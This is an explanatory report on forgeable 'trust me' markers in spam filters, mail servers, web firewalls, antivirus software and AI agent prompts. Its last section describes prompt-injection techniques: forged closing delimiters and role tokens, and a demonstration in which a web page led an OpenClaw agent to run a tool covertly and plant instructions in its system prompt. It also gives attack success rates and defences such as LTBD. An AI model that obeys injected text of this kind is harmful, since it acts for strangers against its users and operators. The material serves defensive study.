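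Every licensee used the same text, so a filter could recognise the mark but could not tell from it whether the sender had a licence. TidBITS, which used the mark itself, asked what would stop spammers from copying it and answered "Nothing", apart from Habeas's lawyers. Habeas also planned to put infringers on a blocklist. It threatened to prosecute counterfeiters for "$1 million and more" and claimed that its service protected over 300 million email addresses, according to The Register's *Habeas sues haiku abusers* (2003). ClickZ's *Habeas Files First Spam Suits* reports that several filters, including SpamAssassin, recognised the mark by then.

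### How much the mark counted

SpamAssassin is a free filter that runs many tests on each message. Each matching test adds or subtracts points, and the filter labels the message as spam if the total reaches a threshold, commonly 5.

SpamAssassin's *HABEAS_ACCREDITED_SOI gets -4.3, but habeas accredits spammers* (2008) includes a real advertisement that shows the arithmetic. A statistical test rated its wording as at least 99% likely to be spam, which added 3.5 points. The message also linked to a site on a blocklist (2.0 points) and contained only HTML, the format of web pages (1.0). An adjustment based on the sender's earlier mail added 0.7. These tests together gave

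3.5 + 2.0 + 1.0 + 0.7 = 7.2

By default, the haiku subtracted 8 points from a message's spam score, according to Skoll (2004) in *Check this X-header out*, a post to a mailing list for mail filter administrators. The 2008 advertisement didn't contain the haiku, but with it the total would have fallen to −0.8. At a threshold of 5, SpamAssassin would catch a message with the haiku only if the other tests gave it at least 13 points. The haiku was weaker than a typical suppression comment because enough other evidence could outweigh it.

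### Lawsuits and forgeries

Habeas filed its first two lawsuits in April 2003. One accused a mortgage marketer and its parent company of copying the mark. The other accused a licensee of breaking the licence terms, so even a licensed mark could appear on what Habeas considered spam. ClickZ reports that defendants in both cases said they did not know what Habeas was, and that Habeas could not find the head of one company to serve the lawsuit.

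In January 2004, spammers began copying the mark in bulk, in messages advertising prescription drugs. The developer of the spam filter SpamSieve responded on 12 January with *Habeas* (2004), a post advising users to switch off the option to honour the mark. According to the post, the mark used to be a very good sign of a legitimate message. One reader was already setting SpamAssassin to add 10 points to the spam score of any message with the mark, which would have penalised honest licensees like TidBITS.

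Two weeks later, *SA rules adjustment* (guenther, 2004) proposed setting SpamAssassin's score for the haiku to zero. The score of −8 came from tests on mail collected before the forgeries began, when the mark still indicated good mail, so the tests could not show how spammers would behave later.

The forgeries also affected SpamAssassin's statistical test, which could be trained automatically by treating messages with very low total scores as examples of good mail. Users reported that it was learning from forged messages, so later spam with similar wording could look legitimate even without the haiku. Setting the score to zero would not undo that training. guenther also suggested making the statistical test ignore the nine header lines.

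By March, Skoll had set the score to zero as well. But Meyer (2004), in *Habeas marked email*, a post to another filter's mailing list, reported only one short burst of spam with the mark. Most of the marked mail Meyer received came from sources such as TidBITS. The mark was still accurate in some mailboxes, but a filter's default score has to work for everyone who uses it.

SpamAssassin did not remove the test immediately. A later rules file (SpamAssassin, 2004) still detects the haiku but gives it no points. The file also includes an inactive example rule that would count the haiku only if the message passed several other tests, such as not coming from a server on certain blocklists. This would limit the damage from forgeries but help fewer of the legitimate senders whose mail had failed those tests by mistake.

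### Why the threat of lawsuits failed

The threat could work only if Habeas could find the people who copied the mark and collect damages from them. It may have discouraged businesses with a known address and something to lose, since for over a year the mark remained a good sign that a message was legitimate. But it did little to deter spammers who could hide. Skoll argued that criminals willing to take over large numbers of other people's computers would hardly worry about copyright.

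ClickZ's *Spam Fighter Habeas Wins One* reports that a federal judge found a spammer's copying of the Habeas mark "specifically designed to circumvent the spam filters" and awarded the company $104,103. Habeas had collected only $3,876 by then, by claiming money that other companies owed the spammer. If Habeas caught one forger in ten and collected that much from each, the expected cost of copying the mark would be about $388, which a large spam campaign might easily earn back.

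A spam filter has to classify each message when it arrives. Even if Habeas later sued and won, the spam would already be in people's inboxes.

### Looking up the sender instead

Habeas later offered a list of accredited senders. When a message arrives, the filter queries Habeas to check whether the IP address of the server that delivered it is on the list. The receiving server gets that address from the connection, so a spammer can't get the exemption by adding text to a message.

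The 2008 advertisement came from a server on this list, so SpamAssassin subtracted 4.3 points, reducing the total from 7.2 to 2.9. The filter still caught the message because the recipient had chosen a strict threshold of 1.0. At a threshold of 5, the accreditation would have let it through.

The recipient complained, and Habeas eventually found that the sender had obtained the address in 2003 through a practice Habeas did not accept, so it removed the sender from the list. In another case, an accredited sender wrote to an address that its owner had published only to catch spammers. The filter added 4 points for this, but the accreditation more than cancelled them.

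In these cases Habeas had misjudged the sender, and such mistakes seem to have been rare. A SpamAssassin developer reported that each of two Habeas list rules had matched only 3 of about 1.6 million spam messages in the project's tests. The list was also easier to correct than the haiku, because Habeas could remove one bad sender without affecting the others. A filter that began ignoring the haiku had to ignore it for every sender.

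### Removing false marks at the border

The haiku had to come from outside to be useful, so a filter could not delete it from incoming mail. But some marks should come only from the operator's own servers. If a message from a stranger carries one, the mark is false and the operator can safely delete it.

Microsoft's mail server software, Exchange, uses internal headers to pass the results of one server's checks to the next. One header contains a spam score from 0 to 9, or the special value −1, which makes the content filter skip the message. According to Microsoft's *Header firewall*, which describes Exchange Server 2013, Exchange removes these headers from messages from untrusted sources. It also removes them from mail sent to untrusted destinations, so that outsiders don't see them.

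Exchange keeps or removes the headers depending on the connector, the configured entry point through which the message arrives. Keeping them requires a special permission, which by default only connections from the organisation's own Exchange servers have. In *Header Firewall*, Suneja tested the feature in Exchange Server 2007 by inserting fake scores at different places among a message's headers, and Exchange removed them all.

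Deleting headers can also remove useful information. Cisco reports that Exchange 2013 removed headers added by Cisco's own mail filter, which caused routing and processing problems. An operator can fix this by giving the trusted filter a separate connector with permission to keep its headers. But if a connector that accepts mail from strangers has the same permission, strangers can use forged scores to get their mail past the spam filter.

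The protection also has to cover every way a message can enter the system. Exchange 2013 has a folder for resubmitting messages exported from its queues. Exchange keeps the internal headers of a file in that folder if another header in the file identifies Exchange as its creator. That header is only text, so the protection depends on who can put files in the folder.

### Test results that outsiders can forge

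Mail servers also check the sender's identity and write the results in a header called Authentication-Results, which other filters and email programs can read. The header includes the name of the organisation or server that made the check. A spammer can write the recipient's organisation there and add that the message passed.

The internet standard *Message Header Field for Indicating Message Authentication Status* (RFC 8601; Kucherawy, 2019) requires mail servers to delete any authentication status header that claims to come from their own organisation, unless it came directly from another trusted server. For example, a server at example.com must delete an outsider's claim that example.com has already checked the message. It then runs its own checks and adds the results.

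Deleting all Authentication-Results headers from incoming mail would be simpler, but the operator may want results from an outside company it trusts, and removing a header can break a digital signature that covers it. Kucherawy therefore suggests that a server could accept these headers from a list of trusted sources and delete the rest. Someone has to update the list as servers change.

RFC 8601 also recommends that email programs ignore the header by default. An operator should turn on its use only after making sure the border server removes forged copies. Programs should also ignore copies of the header inside attached messages, because border servers are unlikely to remove those.

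Kucherawy also describes an arrangement in which servers send the results separately from the message. The border server would refuse such results from anyone, and the delivery server would accept them only from servers it trusts. Outsiders would then have nowhere to write forged results. Separate signalling gave the telephone network similar protection, but adopting this arrangement for email would require changes to how mail servers communicate. Web firewalls, which the next section covers, face a similar problem with headers on web requests.

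### What a signature proves

DKIM, or DomainKeys Identified Mail, lets a receiving server verify a mark that was added outside its own system. The owner of an internet domain, such as example.com, creates a pair of keys, keeps the private key secret, and publishes the public key in the internet's directory of domain names. The sending server uses the private key to compute a signature from the body and selected headers, then adds it to the message. The receiving server fetches the public key and checks that the signature matches the message.

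The haiku was the same in every message, so anyone who received it could copy it into a new message. A DKIM signature depends on the content it covers. If a spammer copies the signature into a message with different wording, the check fails, and the spammer can't compute a new signature without the domain's private key. An exact copy of the original message can still pass, because the signature doesn't depend on which server delivers it.

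A valid DKIM signature shows that a domain took some responsibility for the message, but it doesn't identify the writer or show that the message is harmless. Spammers can register a domain and sign their own mail, or send through a legitimate organisation's hacked server. Kucherawy gives the example of an attacker who registers "examp1e.com", with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. The attacker's mail can pass the DKIM check because it does come from that domain.

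A filter that exempted every signed message would repeat Habeas's mistake, since any spammer can sign. A signature is useful for an exemption when the operator also has a list of domains it trusts, because the signature shows which domain is responsible for the message and the operator can check that domain against the list. Signatures on parts of an AI system's prompt have the same limit.

### Allowlists based on the sender's address

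An allowlist names senders whose mail should skip some or all of the filter's checks. The operator or the recipient keeps the list out-of-band, so a spammer can't add an entry. But many allowlists compare their entries with the "From" address, which is in-band, so the spammer can write it.

Practical 365's *The Hidden Caveat of Safe Senders* describes a message that reached a chief executive's inbox even though it failed both DKIM and SPF, which checks whether a server may send mail for a domain. The executive had added the address to a personal safe sender list after an email from the marketing team went to spam. Spammers can exploit such lists without seeing them. Microsoft's *How to securely add a sender to an allow list in Office 365* warns that executives often mark each other as safe and that attackers guess this.

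Microsoft's guide *Create safe sender lists in EOP* ranks five ways to exempt messages from the company's cloud email filter, from most to least recommended. The Tenant Allow/Block List, which administrators manage for the whole organisation, comes first. A message from an allowed address still has to pass the other checks, such as those on the sender's identity, links and files. Mail flow rules, which administrators write themselves, come second, followed by personal safe sender lists and then lists of trusted server addresses. Allowed sender and domain lists in the spam policy come last, and Microsoft recommends them only for temporary testing.

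Microsoft ranks lists of server addresses below personal safe sender lists, even though a server's internet address is harder to fake than a "From" address. This may be because a personal list affects only one mailbox, while mail from a trusted server can skip spam and identity checks for the whole organisation. Stocker (2025), in *Microsoft Defender for Office 365*, warns against exempting everything that arrives through another company's filter, because phishing messages the filter misses can then go straight to users.

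Microsoft tells administrators never to base a mail flow rule on the sender's domain alone. The rule should also require a pass from DMARC, which checks that the domain in the "From" address matches one verified by SPF or DKIM. If the sender doesn't use these checks, Microsoft recommends allowing only specific server addresses, in a range of at most 256. The DMARC condition reads the Authentication-Results header, so it is safe only if the border server has removed forged copies of that header.

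Microsoft also advises against exempting an organisation's own domain or a popular one, since those are obvious choices for a forger. It recommends bypassing spam filters only temporarily. Tenable's *MS.EXO.12.2v1* restates advice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA not to enable the connection filter's safe list at all, because mail from addresses on it skips spam filtering and identity checks.

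Microsoft's *Secure by default* explains that the cloud filter quarantines malware and messages it confidently identifies as phishing, even if the sender is on an allowed sender list or a personal safe list. Microsoft concluded that those lists were too broad and "causing more harm than good". The policy resembles Rust's "forbid" level, except that the supplier imposes it and the operator can't turn it off. It applies only when an organisation's incoming mail goes directly to Microsoft. If another company's filter receives the mail first, some exemptions can still let such phishing messages through.

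Administrators can sometimes override even these findings by submitting a blocked message to Microsoft and confirming that it is clean. Microsoft then adds an entry to the Tenant Allow/Block List. By default, entries for addresses and domains expire 45 days after their last use. Entries that let one sender use another's address never expire, but each applies only to a particular combination of "From" address and sending servers, so a spammer who copies the address can't use the exemption from a different server.

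## Exemptions in web firewalls and antivirus software

A web application firewall, or WAF, reads each request to a website before the site's own software does, and blocks requests that look like attacks. A request has headers like those of an email, a path that identifies the page or function it is for, and often parameters, which are named fields such as a search term or the text of a comment. The client (the browser or program making the request) writes all of these, so an exemption that depends on any of them is in-band.

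### Why operators exempt some requests

OWASP CRS's *CRS Documentation* describes a free collection of attack-detection rules for several of these firewalls. The rules are generic, and a newly installed firewall has no information about the site behind it. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* gives the example of a blog that lets its authors use HTML in their posts. The blog software accepts only safe HTML, but one of the stricter rules matches a harmless heading. In another example, a user's password looks like a system command, so every login raises an alarm that copies the password into a log file. If the firewall blocks enough legitimate users, the operator comes under pressure to remove it.

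Automated traffic also causes false alarms. According to Apache's *Requests From the Server to Itself*, the Apache web server routinely sends simple requests to itself. Monitoring programs send health checks to see whether a site is running. Lightrun reproduces a 2017 report in which a CRS rule matched a health check because the request used a numeric address instead of a site name. CRS also has rules that detect known crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically. An operator who wants a site to appear in search results may exempt the search engines' crawlers.

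These exemptions can easily be too broad. dune73 (2017) pointed out in *Common Exception 905100 is broken* that a CRS exemption for a server's requests to itself contained a mistake and had never worked. Correcting it would have disabled the firewall for any request for the home page from the server's own address, whatever else the request contained, so an attacker who found a way to send requests from that address could then have bypassed it. dune73 proposed correcting the rule but leaving it switched off.

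### Addresses and browser names that the client supplies

A server can normally read a client's address from the connection. But many sites are behind proxies (servers that accept requests and pass them on) and see only the last proxy's address. To preserve the original address, each proxy adds the address it received the request from to a header called X-Forwarded-For. According to http.dev, the leftmost address in the resulting list should be the client's.

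The client can also send this header with any address in it. The first proxy then adds the client's real address after the false one. Datadog points out that the application cannot distinguish addresses added by proxies from those an attacker made up. HTTP Toolkit warns that if an operator exempts the company's own network and the application reads the leftmost address, a stranger can pretend to be inside that network.

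An operator who knows how many proxies a request passes through can count addresses from the right instead. If there are k trusted proxies and each adds one address, the k-th address from the right is the one that connected to the outermost proxy. Any address further left may be false. The method fails if some requests can reach the application through fewer proxies, because the k-th address may then be one that the client wrote.

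The standard remedy is for the outermost proxy to discard the client's version of the header, much as Exchange's header firewall does for email. F5 recommends that the proxy take the real address from the connection and write it into the header. Vercel, a company that hosts websites, overwrites the header to prevent forgery, but a customer who puts another proxy in front of Vercel loses the visitors' original addresses. Fastly, which runs a network of proxies, keeps the client's version by default, so customers have to set the header themselves when a request first arrives.

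Clients also send a header that names their browser or other program. A search engine's crawler identifies itself this way, but any other program can send the same name. The outermost proxy can remove the name but can't replace it with the true one, because the connection doesn't show what software the client is running. An operator who wants to exempt a crawler should check that the connection comes from an address the search engine publishes.

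### The Next.js header

Next.js is Vercel's framework for building websites. A Next.js application can include middleware, code that runs on a request before the application produces a page. Some sites use it to check whether the visitor has logged in. Middleware can also request a page from its own application, which would normally make the middleware run again and create an endless loop. Vercel's *Postmortem on Next.js Middleware bypass* (2025) explains that Next.js prevented these loops with an internal header. The header indicated that the middleware had already run for a request, so Next.js skipped the middleware.

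Next.js did not check where the header came from, so any outside client could send it and make the application skip its middleware, including the login check. In the terms of the first section, D never ran. Sites that checked permissions again before showing a page were still protected. Vercel says it does not recommend middleware as the only protection, but GitHub classes the flaw, CVE-2025-29927, as critical.

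Next.js' *CVE-2025-29927* (2025) reports that the problem affected only self-hosted sites. Sites hosted by Vercel or Netlify were safe because those hosts route requests in a separate system. Vercel describes its service as "incidentally invulnerable", which is fair, since nobody had designed that separation to stop forged headers.

Security researchers Rachid Allam and Yassir Alam reported the flaw on 27 February 2025. Their first report covered only old versions, so Vercel gave it a low priority. The Next.js team confirmed the flaw on 14 March, then released version 14.2.25 on 17 March and 15.2.3 early on 18 March. The flaw became public on 21 March, but the fixes for older lines were released later, 13.5.9 on 22 March and 12.3.5 on 23 March. For a day or two, attackers could read about the flaw while owners of sites on those lines had no fixed version to install. Those owners could still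 block outside requests that carried the header before the requests reached the application. For version 11, this workaround is the only remedy GitHub lists.

The fixed versions still used the header but tried to verify it. According to Vercel's *CVE-2025-30218*, Next.js generated a random eight-byte value and attached it to the application's own requests. If a request had the internal header without the right value, Next.js removed the header. Eight bytes allow 2⁶⁴ values, too many to guess. But Next.js also attached the value to requests that middleware sent to other companies' servers, and any of those companies could have used it to forge the header. Vercel thought an attack unlikely because the attacker would need to control one of those servers, but it patched the leak and brought forward a plan to remove this way of preventing loops.

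The March 2025 versions of Next.js fix the forged-header flaw but are no longer safe to run, according to a developer's guide to *CVE-2025-29927*, because Next.js has since disclosed other serious flaws. One of these, described in OSV's *GHSA-267c-6grr-h53f* (2026), lets requests avoid middleware checks by reaching the same content through alternative routes. It doesn't involve a forged exemption, but it's another reason to check permissions again inside the application.

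### Cloudflare's certificate checks

Websites need certificates to offer encrypted connections and have to renew them regularly. Before issuing one, a certificate authority checks that the applicant controls the site's domain. The ACME protocol automates this. In one version of the check, the authority gives the applicant a short piece of text, called a token, and then requests it from an agreed path on the site. If a firewall interferes with that request, the renewal fails.

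Cloudflare runs proxies and firewalls for other organisations' websites and manages certificates for many of them. Deshpande, Mitchell and Garofalo (2026) explain in *How we mitigated a vulnerability in Cloudflare’s ACME validation logic* that Cloudflare answers the certificate authority's request itself when it manages the certificate. It therefore switched off some firewall features if the token in the request's path matched any check in progress. This seemed harmless because such a request was not supposed to reach the customer's server.

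But the code did not ask whether the token belonged to the site that the client was requesting. If the token belonged to a different site, Cloudflare had no answer to give, so it passed the request to the customer's server with those firewall features still off. Anyone with a current token for one site could thus get a request past part of another site's firewall. Let T be all the tokens in use at Cloudflare, and T(h) those for site h. The repair changed the condition for the exemption:

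before: the token is in T

after: the token is in T(h)

Cloudflare now switches the features off only when it can answer the request itself, which is the case the exemption was made for. The client still writes the token into the path, but a valid token no longer lets the request reach a server that could be attacked.

The security company FearsOff reported the flaw on 13 October 2025, and Cloudflare disclosed it on 19 January 2026. Cloudflare fixed the flaw in its own systems, so customers had nothing to install, and it found no evidence of malicious use.

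### A forgotten exclusion in OWASP CRS

Path-based exemptions have also caused problems in CRS itself. CRS offers sets of exemptions, called rule exclusions, for popular web applications. These should be off unless the operator turns them on. OWASP CRS (2021) reports that a programming mistake left part of the set for Drupal, a program for managing websites, always on. Three of its rules stopped the firewall from inspecting the body of certain requests, which contains form data and uploaded files.

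The rules matched these requests by the end of the path. Some applications ignore the end of a path, so a request could match the rules for a Drupal upload and reach a completely different application with its body unchecked. According to a comment in the code, "Extensive checks" made sure the uploads were legitimate. The CRS team agreed that the checks were extensive but said they were not comprehensive.

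The team tried to repair the rules but could not reproduce the false alarms they were meant to prevent, and nobody remembered why the rules disabled so much. It removed all three rules in versions 3.1.2, 3.2.1 and 3.3.2, released on 30 June 2021, and accepted that some Drupal users might see new false alarms. The team knew of no attacks that had used the flaw, now listed as CVE-2021-35368.

### Exclusions for one rule and one parameter

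An operator rarely needs to turn off inspection for a whole request. The CRS documentation shows how to exclude a rule everywhere, at one location, for one parameter, or for one parameter at one location. In its narrowest examples, a text field on the page for writing posts triggers a rule against malicious HTML, so the operator tells that rule to skip that field on that page. The rule still checks everything else, and the other rules still check the field.

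If a site has 40 pages with five fields each, removing the rule leaves 200 fields without its protection, while the narrow exclusion leaves only one.

Clients can't edit this exclusion, but they write the path and field name it depends on, just as email senders write the "From" address that some allowlists check. An attacker can therefore put an attack in the exempt field. The exclusion is safe only if the application handles that field properly, as the blog software does by limiting which HTML it accepts. With a narrow exclusion, the operator has only one field to get right.

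Narrow exclusions take more work. Progress' *Resolving false positives with rule exclusions* calls them "very fine-grained and fairly complex", although the company's product can generate the rule. CRS also allows exclusions that depend on a header, which would bring back the problem of forged headers unless a trusted proxy sets the header.

Exclusions also need maintenance. For operators moving to version 4 of its rules, OWASP CRS (2026) suggests discarding the old exclusions and starting again if there are many and nobody knows the reasons for them. The operator then runs the new rules for at least two weeks without blocking anything and adds exclusions for the false alarms. Rarely used pages need testing by hand. In the meantime, a second firewall can keep blocking with the old rules. OWASP CRS also recommends considering whether to change the application instead, since that is usually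 better than weakening a rule.

### The exemption that Cylance's antivirus learned

Antivirus software has the same need to avoid false alarms, but on files. CylancePROTECT, from BlackBerry Cylance, used a neural network to give each program a score from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most harmless). Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the security firm took the product apart and found that it also had an explicit list of exceptions, covering a few dozen families of programs. The product compared a file's features, such as its structure and the text inside it, with those of each family:

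apply the exception if distance(file, family) < threshold

Skylight considered this list hard to abuse. The distance depended on thousands of features, some of them very difficult to change without breaking the program.

One of the listed families was a popular online game. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* suggests that Cylance had listed it to prevent false alarms. Skylight guessed that Cylance had then retrained the network to classify the game correctly, and that the network might have learned to favour text found in the game's files. Skylight added some of that text to known malware, which still worked as before. The score of one hacking tool rose from −852 to +999. With the best version of the method, 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) passed as harmless.

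Cylance's network had learned to treat this text as such strong evidence of harmlessness that it outweighed all the signs of malware still in the file. Nobody at Cylance had written that as a rule. The Habeas haiku worked similarly in SpamAssassin, but its 8 points were a single number that anyone could set to zero. Cylance's network used three large tables of numbers to turn 7,000 features into one score, so there was no single entry to delete. Anyone could also get the marker by buying the game.

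BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the flaw but denied that it was a universal bypass, saying that it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. Skylight had run its modified files on machines protected by the product and reported that nothing else stopped them. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the bypass had a 50% success rate in Cylance's own tests. Even at that rate, an attacker who tries four malicious programs has a 94% chance of getting at least one through, if the results are independent.

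SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* reports that Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without giving Cylance time to prepare a fix, though Skylight held back some details. By 21 July Cylance had corrected the scoring in its cloud service and promised an update for customers' computers within days. It added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. On 7 September Skylight wrote that the method still worked on the home edition. Cylance had said the business edition was fixed, but Skylight could not confirm this.

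The CERT Coordination Center expected the repair to stop the published method and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought attackers could almost certainly still use the remaining features to mislead the network, because researchers had deceived similar networks in areas such as face recognition. It advised developers to keep using fixed rules and signatures of known malware alongside machine learning. It also advised operators to scan downloads at another point, such as the email server, so that an attacker has to get past a second detector, which may not have learned to favour the same game.

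## Tags that mark text as trusted or untrusted inside a prompt

An AI agent's prompt mixes the operator's text with text from strangers, and the software that assembles the prompt usually marks which is which. Some marks are part of a format the model learned in training, and others are tags invented by the application's developers. Either kind can become an exemption marker if a stranger's text can contain a convincing copy of it.

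### How software assembles a prompt

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write the input to a model as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt containing the operator's instructions, u is the user's message, and d is data such as web pages, emails and tool outputs. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as information. Drawing on AI companies' documents, they rank the provider's system prompt above the developer's instructions and both above the user's message. Tool outputs, fetched pages and text quoted inside a user's message have no authority, however official they sound.

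The model receives all this as one sequence, so the sequence itself has to show where each part begins. Chat models use role tokens, which open and close the turns of the system, the user and the assistant. Fetched content often sits inside one of those turns beside other text, so many developers put boundary markers of their own around it:

operator's rules, user's request, opening marker, web page, closing marker

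The operator's rules then include an instruction not to obey anything between the two markers.

Role tokens should be harder to forge than boundary markers, because they have reserved numbers that ordinary typing should never produce. But the *Prompt injection* page for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own computers, warns that some programs for self-hosting models turn the typed characters of a role token into the real token, even in the middle of a document. A web page containing those characters could then start what looks to the model like a new system turn. According to OpenClaw's page, OpenAI and Anthropic already guard against this in their hosted services.

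### The forged closing tag

The opening marker around a web page marks the text after it as untrusted, so an attacker has little reason to forge it. The closing marker shows where the untrusted text ends. If the page contains a copy of the closing marker followed by an instruction, the model may mistake the instruction for one from the operator or the user. The page's author has then exempted that instruction from the rule about untrusted text, much as a suppression comment exempts a line of code.

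An ordinary program could prevent this by storing the page's length and ignoring any closing marker before the end, but a language model has to infer where the page ends from the text alone.

Damianakis and Psounis call this kind of attack structural spoofing. It is one of six classes in PIAtlas, their taxonomy of prompt injection, which keeps the attacker's request fixed and classifies the other changes an attacker can make to the text to get the model to comply. Structural spoofing changes where the text seems to come from. Its five techniques are fake delimiters, fake control tokens, data fields that present the text as trusted, invented conversation turns and fake tool results. A claim of authority in plain prose belongs to a different class, social engineering.

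To compare the taxonomy with real attacks, Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 attack instructions and used a language model to label 8,663 of them. Attacks usually combined classes. The most common pair, found in 1,633 records, was structural spoofing with a manipulated instruction, as when the text fakes the end of the assistant's answer and then gives a new command. These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. In two competitions that supplied part of the collection, only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their aim.

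### OpenClaw's markers and their repairs

In February 2026, MITRE (2026) described a demonstration against OpenClaw by the security company HiddenLayer. A web page abused the agent's control tokens to get the model to run a powerful tool without the user noticing. The resulting script then planted instructions in future system prompts, so untrusted text gained a permanent place among the operator's rules.

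OpenClaw now puts boundary markers around outside content, along with a line giving its source and, in most cases, a security notice. It removes the role tokens of several model families from that content and replaces any copies it finds of its own boundary markers with a harmless note.

A search for the exact marker is easy to evade, and copies of OpenClaw's code and changelog record at least three repairs to it. One expanded the list of angle-bracket lookalikes that OpenClaw converts to ordinary angle brackets before searching. A later fix deletes invisible characters before the search, because they could split the marker's name without changing how it looked. Another, *fix(security): harden replaceMarkers() to catch space/underscore boundary marker variants*, makes the search recognise names with altered spacing because, according to a comment in the code, language models may still read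 such variants as real boundary markers.

That comment identifies the underlying difficulty. Let S be the set of imitations that the search finds, and M the set of strings that the model would accept as a closing marker. The wrapper is safe from forgery only if

every string in M is also in S

The developers decide what is in S, but nobody can list M, because it depends on the model and on the surrounding text. Each repair adds only the variants that someone has thought of. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* rates the remaining risk as medium because "novel escapes [are] discovered regularly", and recommends also checking the model's output.

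OpenClaw has settings that turn the wrapping off for some sources, including incoming Gmail messages and scheduled jobs. These are exemptions too, but the operator sets them outside the content. The documentation recommends using them only briefly, for debugging, and isolating the agent while they are in use.

### A random number in each marker

OpenClaw also puts a random identifier in each pair of markers. In openskynet's *external-content.ts*, apparently a copy of OpenClaw's code, the identifier is eight random bytes. Someone writing a malicious web page has to finish it before OpenClaw generates the identifier, so they have practically no chance of including the right one.

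Each wrapper needs a new number so that an old one can't be used to close it. If OpenClaw used one number for a whole session and the agent repeated it in a message to a stranger, the stranger could write an exact closing marker in the next page the agent read.

Next.js used a random value of the same length to verify its internal header, but there a program compared the two values and rejected anything that didn't match. In OpenClaw's prompt the reader is a language model, which might accept a closing marker with the wrong number or with none. The random number stops an attacker from writing an exact copy, but a rough one may be persuasive enough. OpenClaw therefore still has to remove imitations, with or without an identifier. (Cryptographically signed segments, which a later section covers, allow a program to do the checking.)

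### What HTML escaping protects

Another approach is to alter the untrusted text so that it can't contain a working marker. Websites have long done this to stop visitors from inserting HTML into a page. They escape the text, replacing characters such as angle brackets with codes that a browser displays as the original characters but does not treat as HTML.

Many developers build prompts with Handlebars, a tool designed for web pages that fills slots in a template. It escapes the inserted text by default, but developers can insert it unchanged. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) examined whether the default also protects a prompt.

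The first part of the study checked which role markers survive escaping, which required no model. Escaping broke all the ChatML, Llama 3 and XML-style markers, since they all contain angle brackets. It had no effect on Markdown headings or on role names followed by a colon, because Handlebars replaces none of their characters. Llama 2's format mixes angle and square brackets, and a third of its markers survived. A developer who follows the documented advice gets no warning that the protection depends on the marker format.

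Rashidi then ran 5,760 trials on four models, in 16 scenarios such as summarising a document or sorting email. The attacker controlled only the inserted text. In half of the attacks, the attacker tried to make the model abandon its task and output a chosen word.

| Model | Success with text inserted unchanged | Success with text escaped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% |
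| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The two-point difference for GPT-4.1 mini could be due to chance. In the other half of the attacks, which tried to extract a secret, escaping made no statistically significant difference for any model.

For GPT-4o mini, the effect of escaping varied with the type of marker, which the averages obscure. Escaping cut the attack success rate from 56% to 12% with Llama 3 markers, but the rate stayed at 100% with role names and colons. With XML-style tags, it fell only from 94% to 75% even though escaping had broken every tag, so most of those attacks evidently didn't need a working marker.

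The study probably overstates the danger to a well-built application. It sent each prompt as a single user message, so the operator's real instructions were not in a system turn and had the same standing as the forged ones. Some template systems do work this way, including Microsoft's Semantic Kernel as Rashidi describes it. All four models it tested also predate 2026.

### When the model disregards a genuine marker

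A model can see a genuine marker and still follow instructions in the text it wraps. OpenClaw lists this risk separately from escaping the wrapper and rates it high, compared with medium for escaping. Random numbers and better searches don't help. OpenClaw recommends handling wrapped content in a separate context. For example, an agent without tools can read a web page and pass a summary to the main agent. The summary could still repeat a malicious instruction, but the agent that reads the original page can do little damage.

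The success rate of attacks depends heavily on the model. OpenClaw's documentation cites a 2026 public contest with 272,000 attacks, in which an attack counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. According to the documentation, attackers who adapt to a defence have beaten leading defences more than 80% of the time.

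Telling the model to ignore malicious content works poorly, at least for small models. In *LTBD*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested such a reminder on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. On one benchmark, attacks succeeded 94.7% of the time with the reminder and 93.75% with no defence.

Two methods from 2024 tried to make models better at separating instructions from untrusted text. Spotlighting, from Microsoft, marks the untrusted text with delimiters or encodes it so that the model can tell it from instructions. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels and trains the model to follow only the instruction channel. Damianakis and Psounis class both as mitigations rather than fixes. They also point to attack programs, trained by trial and error, that defeat defences of StruQ's type, which are built into a model by training.

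StruQ held up well in Zhao and colleagues' tests, but it lowered the quality of the models' ordinary answers. It also requires retraining the model, which an operator often can't do.

### Delimiters that the model learns

Zhao and colleagues propose a lighter method, Learnable Trust-Boundary Delimiters (LTBD). It adds four tokens to the model's vocabulary to mark where the trusted instruction and the untrusted data each begin and end. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent these tokens. LTBD marks only the edges of the text, whereas Zverev and colleagues' rotation, described earlier, changes every data token.

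The training set has about 51,000 examples, half of them unchanged. In the other half, Zhao and colleagues added an injected instruction to each example that came with outside data. For each attacked example, the original model supplies two answers: y⁺ is its answer to the clean version, and y⁻ its answer to the version with the attack. Training then minimises

L = −log p(y⁺) − 0.3 × log σ(0.1 × [log p(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)])

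Here p is the probability that the model with the new delimiters gives an answer, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The first term makes the good answer more likely, and the second widens the gap between the good answer and the one the attacker wanted. For clean examples, only the first term applies.

The table gives the range across four small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The first four rows show how often attacks succeeded on each benchmark. The last row shows how often GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's when there was no attack.

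| Test | No defence | StruQ (full retraining) | LTBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm | 55.3–93.8% | 0% | 0% |
| SEP | 74.5–86.6% | 0.2–2.0% | 1.6–2.0% |
| TaskTracker | 16.4–37.2% | 0.2% | 0.1–0.2% |
| CyberSecEval2 | 34.6–50.9% | 3.6–10.9% | 1.8–12.7% |
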